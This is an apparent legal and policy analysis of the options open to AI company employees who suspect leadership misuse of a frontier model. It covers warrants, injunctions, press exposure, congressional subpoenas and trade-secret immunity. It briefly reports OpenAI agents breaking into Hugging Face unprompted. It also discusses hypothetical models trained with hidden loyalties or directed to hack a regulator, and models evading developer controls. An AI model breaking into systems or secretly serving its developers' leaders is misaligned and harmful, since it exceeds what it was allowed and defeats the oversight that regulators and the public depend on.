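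The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, but only four people used a process that could have paid them for their report or compensated them for retaliation, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how people would respond if rewards were widely available. The experiments that Beri and Baker cite suggest that rewards increase reporting, though the evidence on whether they weaken moral motives is mixed.

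Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. The figure is a range because the researchers couldn't establish what happened in some cases. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Dodd-Frank would leave people who report internally first unprotected until they contact the SEC. Only four whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified.

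Thirty cases is a small sample. They come from lists of people who became well known, which probably explains why so few were anonymous. The sample also leaves out people who reported without success and people who kept quiet, so it can't show how much protection or money would have changed their minds. Most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees, so the findings on anonymity may not apply to a secret that only a handful of people know.

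Paying whistleblowers is still a plausible recommendation, but a percentage reward depends on the size of the penalty. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the whistleblower would receive $300,000. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Most people at frontier companies would probably think $300,000 too little to give up their career for.

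Money also wouldn't remove employees' doubt that anyone will act on their warnings. That doubt discouraged at least 40% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, nearly as many as feared retaliation, and these were people who reported anyway. Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed office to process tips and advise people who are unsure whether to report, but Grassley's bill would not create one.

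## What can prosecutors and courts compel?

The intrusion in the break-in case is itself a crime, so federal authorities can investigate it even if no investor was deceived and no government contract was involved. With a judge's approval, agents can copy a company's records before its chief executive knows about the investigation. Stopping the company from using the model usually takes a separate civil order, which the employee who gave the warning can rarely request.

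### Proving that a person ordered the break-in

To convict the chief executive under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prosecutors would have to prove that the unauthorised access was intentional. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

Intent may be the hardest part to prove. The chief executive could claim that they only asked the model to research the regulator and that it hacked the network on its own. A jury might believe this, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The chief executive's instructions to the model would therefore be better evidence of intent than traces of the attack on the regulator's network. It would also help to show that the chief executive had the safeguards removed, or read the stolen emails and told the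 model to continue.

The engineer who removed the safeguards could face charges too, if they knew what the model was for. The engineer should have a lawyer approach the prosecutors first, to negotiate limits on how prosecutors can use the engineer's account. Federal law also makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Only prosecutors can enforce that law, so an engineer in California who wanted to sue over a dismissal would rely on section 1102.5.

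### What a search warrant requires

To get a warrant, investigators must convince a judge that they have probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. That case began with an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. The letter alone would not have been enough, but police confirmed some of its predictions about the couple's travel. In the break-in case, investigators could ask the regulator whether anyone had entered its network at the time the engineer gave.

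The warrant must also describe what the agents are looking for. "All computers at the company" would be too broad, so an engineer who can name the logging system, account and dates saves investigators a lot of work. Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the search, but they can copy whole storage devices and examine them later, which may take months.

A judge can let agents seize property used in a crime, which might include the model. But seizing one copy would not stop the company from running another. Seizing every copy could cut off millions of customers, and a judge would probably hesitate to allow that over one stolen mailbox. If prosecutors charge the chief executive, the judge can require the executive to stay off the company's systems as a condition of release before trial.

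Investigators can sometimes have records preserved before they get a warrant. If a cloud provider stores the logs, investigators can require it to keep them for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. A court can later forbid the provider to tell the company about a demand for the data. If the company stores its own logs, a letter asking it to preserve them could alert the accused. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun, but the penalty may not deter someone who already expects to go to prison.

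Prosecutors can also use a grand jury, which can subpoena documents and testimony without probable cause. The right against self-incrimination lets the chief executive refuse to testify, but it doesn't let the company withhold documents. A subpoena relies on the company to find and deliver the records, so a warrant is safer when the accused controls them.

The FBI has agents who investigate computer intrusions and could understand much of this evidence. They would probably need outside help to tell which version of a model made the attack and whether it was part of an authorised test. A hidden loyalty would be harder for them to investigate, but they might be able to get a warrant before any sale, once the leaders had begun pitching the model as an honest product. Wire fraud covers a scheme to cheat customers even if it fails. They could not get a warrant in the private-use case because it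 involves no crime.

### If the accused leaders are close to the government

Federal prosecutors work under the US attorney general, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The president can also pardon a federal crime, even before anyone has brought charges.

A recent case involving Nvidia raised suspicions of favouritism. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and passing a case to prosecutors can be a sign that investigators are taking it seriously. Outsiders can't tell whether favouritism influenced the decision. An employee whose chief executive has influence with the president would face the same uncertainty about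 how the FBI would handle a report.

Leaders who had hacked a critic as a favour to an official might have another defence, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts government agencies' lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work. But they would have to show that the intrusion was lawfully authorised, and an official's private request would hardly be enough.

State prosecutors do not answer to the president, and a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes. California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, applies to a person who causes "by any means" access to a computer from another jurisdiction. This wording fits a chief executive in San Francisco who directs a model to hack a regulator's computers in Washington. The state attorney general or a local district attorney could bring the case, and both can seek search warrants.

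At least one state, Florida, has opened a criminal investigation of a frontier company. It began investigating OpenAI in April 2026, after a man accused of a mass shooting had allegedly used ChatGPT before the attack, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That investigation concerns a customer's conduct and has not led to any publicly known charges against the company. State prosecutors also have political interests and can lose elections. In November 2026, Democrats won the attorney general's office in five states where they had not held it, including Iowa and Kansas, which had both sued OpenAI a month earlier. The new attorneys general will decide whether to continue those suits.

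### How fast a court can act

A civil court can order a company to stop before anyone has proved the whole case. The fastest such order is a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue without hearing from the company if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the company agrees.

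A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the trial, but the company must have a chance to respond first. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar near whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged. It held that anyone seeking an injunction must show that:

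- they are likely to win the case;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, since a mere possibility is not enough;
- the balance of hardship favours them;
- the order is in the public interest.

In the break-in case, a regulator with the model's logs could probably meet all four conditions for a narrow order that forbids the company to hack the regulator and requires it to preserve the logs. Money can't make stolen emails confidential again, and the company would lose nothing legitimate by complying. An order to shut the model down would be much harder to get. A private party usually also has to post security to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a shutdown cost the company $10 million a day, a 14-day order could require $140 million in security.

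Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models shows how unpredictably courts can weigh competing interests. On 26 March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk and against an order for all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Faegre Drinker, 2026). But in a parallel case in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by the radio station WFMD, and thought it less important than the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war. Leaders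 accused of misuse could make a similar argument if the military depended on their model.

State courts apply their own tests, which can be easier for a government to meet. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He argues that a state enforcing its consumer-protection law needs to show only that it is likely to win, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that an order under that law would have force outside Florida, where OpenAI trains its models.

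Florida sued OpenAI in June. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, and a federal judge did not send it back to state court until mid-September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A month after Uthmeier's motion, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described it as a request. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. One of them, Arkansas, wants a court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. No court had publicly granted any of these halts by early December.

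### Who may ask for an injunction

A court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which usually means that the conduct has injured them or soon will, and that a court order would help. Officials can also sue where a statute allows it. For example, the US attorney general can ask a federal court to stop a wire fraud that someone is "about to" commit. If the attorney general chose to sue, the court could stop the sale of a model with a hidden loyalty.

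The victim of a computer break-in can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for damages and an injunction. The victim must normally have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the break-in. The greater difficulty is that a critic whose computers were broken into may not know it. An employee could tell the critic, but the law probably doesn't protect that disclosure unless the critic is also a public agency.

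The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director can't sue on the company's behalf just because of their position. But Delaware law lets a director inspect company records for a purpose related to the job, and a judge can enforce that right. A lone director who can't win a board vote could still get the usage logs this way.

Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, though they must usually ask the board to act first or show that asking would be pointless. At public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, they can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. This requires 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion.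 Anthropic is now listed, so $2 million in shares is enough there, and some long-serving employees probably own that much.

Such a suit is one of the few ways to bring the private-use case before a judge. It would be hard to win because Delaware law protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgment would have approved them.

An employee without enough shares usually has standing to sue only over retaliation. If the employee wins, a judge can order the company to reinstate them, but the leaders would still have access to the model.

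### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk had far more money than any employee, and he still failed to stop OpenAI's restructuring. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. A donor ordinarily can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, because enforcing that purpose is the attorney general's job. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would give him his own right to sue.

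He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction against the restructuring because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She offered him an early trial instead. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial began.

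The judgment came on 18 May 2026, 21 months after the federal filing. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he did not fully understand what OpenAI had become until 2023, but OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. Similarly, if an employee sends the victim of a break-in a dated letter about it and the victim does nothing for three years, a court may decide that it is too late to sue.

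The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk, so it never considered the remedies he wanted, which included Altman's removal and an end to the new corporate structure. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no ruling was publicly known by early December. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal by xAI in a separate case about trade secrets.

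The suit did bring out a lot of information. Sutskever's memo, his account of how the directors used it, and Kolter's testimony about delayed releases all came from witnesses who had to answer under oath. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from testifying. But Sutskever testified almost two years after the board dismissed Altman, so his evidence was of little use to anyone who wanted to influence that decision.

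### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Secretary ask a federal court in Washington for a 45-day stop order. The bill became public when Politico reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, no other federal agency could suspend a model. The danger would have to be imminent, reach the same threshold of casualties or damage as in SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

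Outside evaluators would examine each company and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The company could choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. In the concealment case, an employee could therefore start the process by telling the evaluator about the suppressed biological test. The break-in is too small to qualify as an imminent danger. A hidden loyalty would probably not qualify either, because a model that secretly serves its developer's leaders is not obviously evading its developer's controls.

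Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He also pointed out that the court could halt a model the company was using only internally. This would matter in most cases of leadership misuse, and even Mowshowitz called it a big improvement.

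Anthropic has faced orders that no judge had reviewed. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models in June, the company shut them off for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security noted that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic.

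Critics thought the draft could make an order too hard to get. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the judge would give the government's findings no deference and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He argued that this might make an order harder to get than under existing law. This is plausible, but no court has yet halted a frontier model under existing law, so nobody knows how hard it is now. Mowshowitz compared the draft with workplace-safety law, which lets the Labor Secretary get a restraining order against an imminent danger before the employer has been heard. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would clearly count as "present or impending", the draft's term for imminent.

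Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because of its narrower emergency power. He thought limiting that power could make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

Distrust of the executive is also a reason not to let the Commerce Secretary decide alone whether to go to court. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with current secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not announced any finding against him. If only the secretary could go to court, an employee at a company with similar ties to the secretary would have nobody else to ask for a stop order. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

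Cimino promised to revise the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate companies' ability to shut down their models. Wiblin notes that this might not let states halt a model themselves. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts still called the text an early, private draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No revised version had become public by early December.

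## What can the press and Congress achieve by exposure?

A newspaper can publish an employee's warning without permission from a judge, a board or the Commerce Secretary. It can't demand logs, halt a model or dismiss anyone, but a published story reaches directors, staff, customers, investors and officials at the same time, and some of them do have those powers. Directors also read the story without the chief executive rewording it first.

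Wiblin argues that pressure from exposure can work faster than government, partly because AI companies worry that their staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. But staff don't always side with the accuser. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Piper wrote, in a passage reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned, which for many people were worth millions of dollars.

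Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May, Piper published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox had found Altman's signature on 2023 incorporation papers that gave OpenAI wide authority to take equity back. Piper also reported that the company had pressured people to sign, giving at least two of them seven days. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused, OpenAI told him that he would be shut out of future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, he would have kept his shares but had little chance of selling them.

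Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also dropped the ban from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover people whose agreements banned criticism by both sides, and Piper noted that OpenAI had not yet promised to let its critics take part in share sales.

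Six days passed between the first article and the memo. OpenAI might have changed the terms anyway, since its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said staff had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier. But the provision dated from 2019, and the company made larger concessions as more documents came out. That timing is hard to explain without the publicity. Sayidali and colleagues also credit the media coverage, and point out that the law offered little protection. The later complaint to the SEC about the same agreements has no publicly known result.

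### Why misuse would be harder to prove

The exit agreement proved the threat in plain words that readers could understand without an engineer's help. Many former employees had received similar papers, so Piper could compare copies and OpenAI could not easily tell who had leaked them. The company could hardly deny its own signatures. It could also fix the problem easily, by deleting a few clauses without anybody losing their job.

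The break-in case has almost none of these advantages. The log might record an authorised test, or be a forgery, and perhaps only two people could have copied it. A newspaper that wrongly accuses a chief executive of a crime may face a libel suit, so its lawyers would want more evidence than one file. Even if the regulator confirmed the intrusion, the chief executive would risk losing their job and perhaps going to prison, so they would concede much less readily than OpenAI did.

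The concealment case is closer to what Vox had. A reporter could show that the suppressed test result contradicts the published safety statement while leaving out anything that would help someone make a weapon. A hidden loyalty would be the hardest case to report, because the reporter would have to interpret training data and the company's engineers could offer an innocent explanation for the data.

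The press may be the best recipient of a warning in the private-use case, because a newspaper can publish a story its readers care about even if no law was broken. Legislators would care a great deal if they learned that a company had used a private model to study their weaknesses. The leaders could truthfully say they had done nothing illegal, but they would have lost the secrecy that made the scheme useful.

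### How a reporter checks a tip

An investigative reporter first wants to know who the source is and how they know what they claim. Few newspapers would accuse a chief executive on the word of a stranger, but a reporter who knows the source's name can still keep it from readers. The employee should agree the terms before revealing anything, because a source can't impose them afterwards. "Off the record" usually means that the reporter can't publish the information, while "on background" means that the reporter can publish it without the name. Reporters use these phrases differently, so the employee should ask what the reporter means by them.

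Piper next read a termination agreement, a later version that relied on a different threat, the incorporation papers that supposedly authorised it, and finally the signature page. Four experts in employment law told Piper whether the terms were normal. An employee with evidence of a break-in could help a reporter take similar steps by explaining which system produced a log and which other record should match it.

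The reporter then looks for other people who know the same facts independently. For example, in a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people supported the central claim that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security for years. Only one person was the source for the detail that an executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work, and other facts came from a court filing. Stating how many sources support each claim lets readers judge how well supported it is, but it also reveals to the company how many people talked.

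Finally, the reporter asks the company to respond to the allegations. This is fair to the accused and catches mistakes, but it also warns a chief executive who can delete logs. The employee should ask when the reporter plans to contact the company, and whether anyone with the power to preserve the records will know about the allegations by then.

### What can happen to the source

SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who makes a disclosure to the public. Federal securities law doesn't help much either, because of *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). Boeing fired Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors who had worried about the company's compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley, for speaking to a Seattle newspaper. The act protects reports to regulators and Congress, and the auditors argued that a news story causes information to reach both. The Ninth Circuit held that the act protects only reports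 to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where most of the frontier companies are.

US federal labour law gives most employees who are not supervisors some protection when they act together over their pay and conditions, which can include talking to reporters. Exit agreements are a working condition but the hacking of a regulator is not, so the sources for a story like Vox's on exit agreements may have had a better claim to protection than an employee who reveals such hacking. European law allows some employees to go public once other routes have failed or would be futile.

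Shield laws protect reporters rather than their sources. California's prevents courts from jailing journalists for contempt when they refuse to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court used it to stop Apple from subpoenaing information about who had leaked its product plans to two websites. There is no federal shield law. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let reporters withhold their sources from grand juries, and in 2005 Judith Miller of the New York Times spent 85 days in jail for refusing to name a source. A reporter's promise of confidentiality therefore protects a source better in a California civil suit than in a federal criminal investigation.

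A company may be able to identify a source without the reporter's help, by searching its own systems and questioning its own staff. OpenAI reportedly fired the three safety researchers after checking their personal phones, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wiblin cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the firings grew out of a leak investigation.

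Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information and deny being the source of an article in The Information, a technology news outlet, about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach* (2026). If the researchers are right, people who leaked nothing can lose their jobs in a leak investigation, and colleagues of a real source face the same danger.

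### Help from AIWI and Psst

Two nonprofits offer help to employees who haven't yet decided whom to tell. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask, for example, what paperwork normally accompanies a test against an outside network. The answer might show whether the test had an innocent explanation.

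Psst, which helps people in technology companies and government, offers an encrypted "digital safe". A worker can leave information there and wait until someone else deposits a similar concern. Psst's lawyers can then help them decide whether to approach a regulator or a reporter. This makes each person less exposed and gives a reporter a second source. The safe suits the hidden-loyalty case, where one engineer may have seen strange training data and another a strange test result. It would help little in the break-in case if only one engineer knows, and the logs could be lost while that engineer waits for a match.

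Neither group can order a company to do anything or guarantee that an employee keeps their job. An employee should ask whether they are speaking to a lawyer who represents them. Conversations with that lawyer are normally privileged, so a court can't usually force the lawyer to reveal them. Conversations with other staff at a support group may not be privileged.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. He had first raised his concerns with his managers and considered a job in safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, AP reported, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

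Senator Bernie Sanders responded the next day by saying he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, and he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that month, according to Common Dreams. Sanders had already called for AI safeguards, so Coxon may have affected the timing of the bill more than the idea behind it. The bill is not known to have become law.

On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, and that frontier development has to slow down. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned of subpoenas. The speaker planned to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against SpaceX's AI unit, which had not complied. The council was considering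 several bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Coxon's warning gave him a public platform and helped bring companies before lawmakers, but by early December no agency was publicly known to have ordered a company to change anything because of it.

This was probably the most that a general warning could achieve. Coxon complained about an industry-wide race, which legislators can address but which gives investigators no specific act to examine. He also took less legal risk than a source who hands over a log, because his argument did not depend on secret documents.

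Confidentiality agreements may keep employees from giving specifics. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the right to warn. Sherwood News found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. The signatories had agreed not to say more, and the letter was partly about such agreements.

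To get a particular act of misuse stopped, an employee needs to be as specific in public as in a letter to a director or a prosecutor. A public statement that "our leaders can't be trusted with this model" might reach millions of people without giving any of them something to check.

### What Congress adds

Congressional committees, unlike reporters, can compel people to produce documents and testify. Lying under oath is a crime, and a confidentiality agreement is no more an excuse for silence than it is in court. An employee who is willing to testify can therefore ask a committee to subpoena them, so that they are legally required to speak. A subpoena doesn't give the employee a right to sue if the company retaliates, so they would still need a law that protects reports to Congress, such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

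Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody can sue or prosecute members of Congress for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that he could not face charges for this, although the clause did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher. A member could similarly read a company's internal log aloud at a hearing, but the clause would not protect the employee who supplied it.

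A congressional subpoena can expose a company's misconduct even when the company resists, as it did in the Senate's investigation of Backpage, a classified-advertising site. A subcommittee subpoenaed the site's documents in October 2015, and its chief executive refused to provide them. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of child sex trafficking. In January 2017, the night before a hearing on the findings, the company closed its section for adult advertisements. The subcommittee had no power to close the section itself, but brought about the closure through exposure, 15 months after demanding the documents.

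The majority party decides who gets a subpoena. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that members of the minority can't call a hearing or compel a witness. They can only write letters and hope for an answer.

### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI

Casar and other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI with questions on 10 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. They also wrote to the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to have AI chief executives testify under oath. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. As of 10 August, there was no sign that he would agree.

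OpenAI replied to the Democrats on 31 August. The Democrats later complained that the reply did not mention two employees who had warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The lawmakers knew about those warnings from the New York Times, according to Constantin. Because they had no subpoena power, they depended on press reports to learn what OpenAI had left out.

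On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote again. They asked what the fired researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November but had no way to enforce the deadline.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was better placed because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions, asked for records by 1 October and accused it of having "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president, Chris Painter, called for companies to publish more about such incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports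 that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley is not publicly known to have subpoenaed OpenAI.

A House chair can move much faster, as Nvidia's case shows. On 12 November, a letter from three Republican House chairmen gave Jensen Huang until 8 p.m. the next day to accept an interview about chip exports or receive a subpoena. One of them told reporters on the day of the letter that Huang had agreed to testify, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). The chairmen had first approached him eight days earlier. They were acting on press reports, so a well-sourced story about misuse of a model could prompt a similar demand if a chair took an interest.

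### What changes in January 2027

The November election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. When the new Congress begins in January, they will chair the committees and have the power to issue subpoenas. They have signalled that they will examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. Casar and his colleagues could get answers that OpenAI was free to withhold in 2026, if a committee chair agrees to demand them.

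In early December it was still unclear which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Its members understand the subject and have contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

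The change of majority also affects where an employee should send a warning. Until early January, only a Republican chair such as Hawley can threaten a company with a subpoena. After that, Hawley will need a Democrat's cooperation. An employee whose leaders are close to the president may find the new Democratic chairs more willing to investigate. But if a company defies them, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute it for contempt. If the department declines, the committee may have to go to court, as the Senate did with Backpage.

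## What evidence may an employee lawfully hand over?

Prosecutors, congressional committees and reporters can do more with a warning if it comes with documents. But the documents that would prove misuse of a model usually belong to the company, and many contain its trade secrets. Federal law gives employees immunity from trade secret claims when they show such documents in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters or independent evaluators, and it may not stop the company from firing the employee or suing for breach of contract.

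### Why evidence of misuse is usually a trade secret

Under California law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of the information inside a frontier company fits this definition. In the break-in case, the usage log records the chief executive's instructions, but competitors may also learn from it what an unreleased model can do. A training record that contains evidence of a hidden loyalty also reveals how the company trains its models.

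The conclusion of a safety test may be easier to share than the test itself. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company's safety processes could be trade secrets, but a finding of substantial risk may not be. An employee in the concealment case could therefore report that the model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon without explaining how the testers found this out.

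Taking a trade secret can be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires prosecutors to show that the person meant to use the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An employee who only wants to report a crime doesn't obviously fit that description. A civil lawsuit is the more realistic threat, because the company can sue without proving any of this.

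### The federal immunity, condition by condition

Congress created the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that Congress wanted to spare employees an expensive lawsuit. Courts already recognised a limited right to reveal secrets in the public interest, but an employee might have had to go to court to establish it. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets that section's conditions.

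The employee must disclose the evidence in confidence, to a lawyer or to a "Federal, State, or local government official". The official doesn't have to be responsible for AI or have any power over the company. The FBI, California's attorney general and the US testing centre would all qualify, and a member of Congress presumably would too.

The European Commission and Britain's AI Security Institute probably would not qualify, since "Federal, State, or local" most naturally means American. Sending them trade secrets could also fall under a separate economic espionage law, which carries up to 15 years in prison for taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Prosecution for reporting to a safety regulator seems unlikely, and a report that describes the misuse without technical details would carry much less risk.

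The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The suspicion doesn't have to turn out to be right. "Solely" is a stricter condition, because the company could argue that the immunity doesn't apply to an employee who also used the documents to negotiate a bigger severance payment or took them to a new job.

This condition excludes the private-use case, in which the leaders break no clear law. It may also exclude some reports that SB 53 protects, because a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general even if nobody has broken a law. SB 53 bars developers from enforcing a contract that prevents such a report. A judge might conclude that a trade secret claim over the same report must also fail, but no court is known to have decided this.

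The immunity also covers secrets in a complaint or other court document if the employee files it under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secrets to their lawyer and use them in the case, as long as they file any document containing the secrets under seal.

Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Companies have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or in a policy that the agreements refer to. Otherwise, the company can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the worker in a federal trade secret case, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*.

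### What the immunity leaves out

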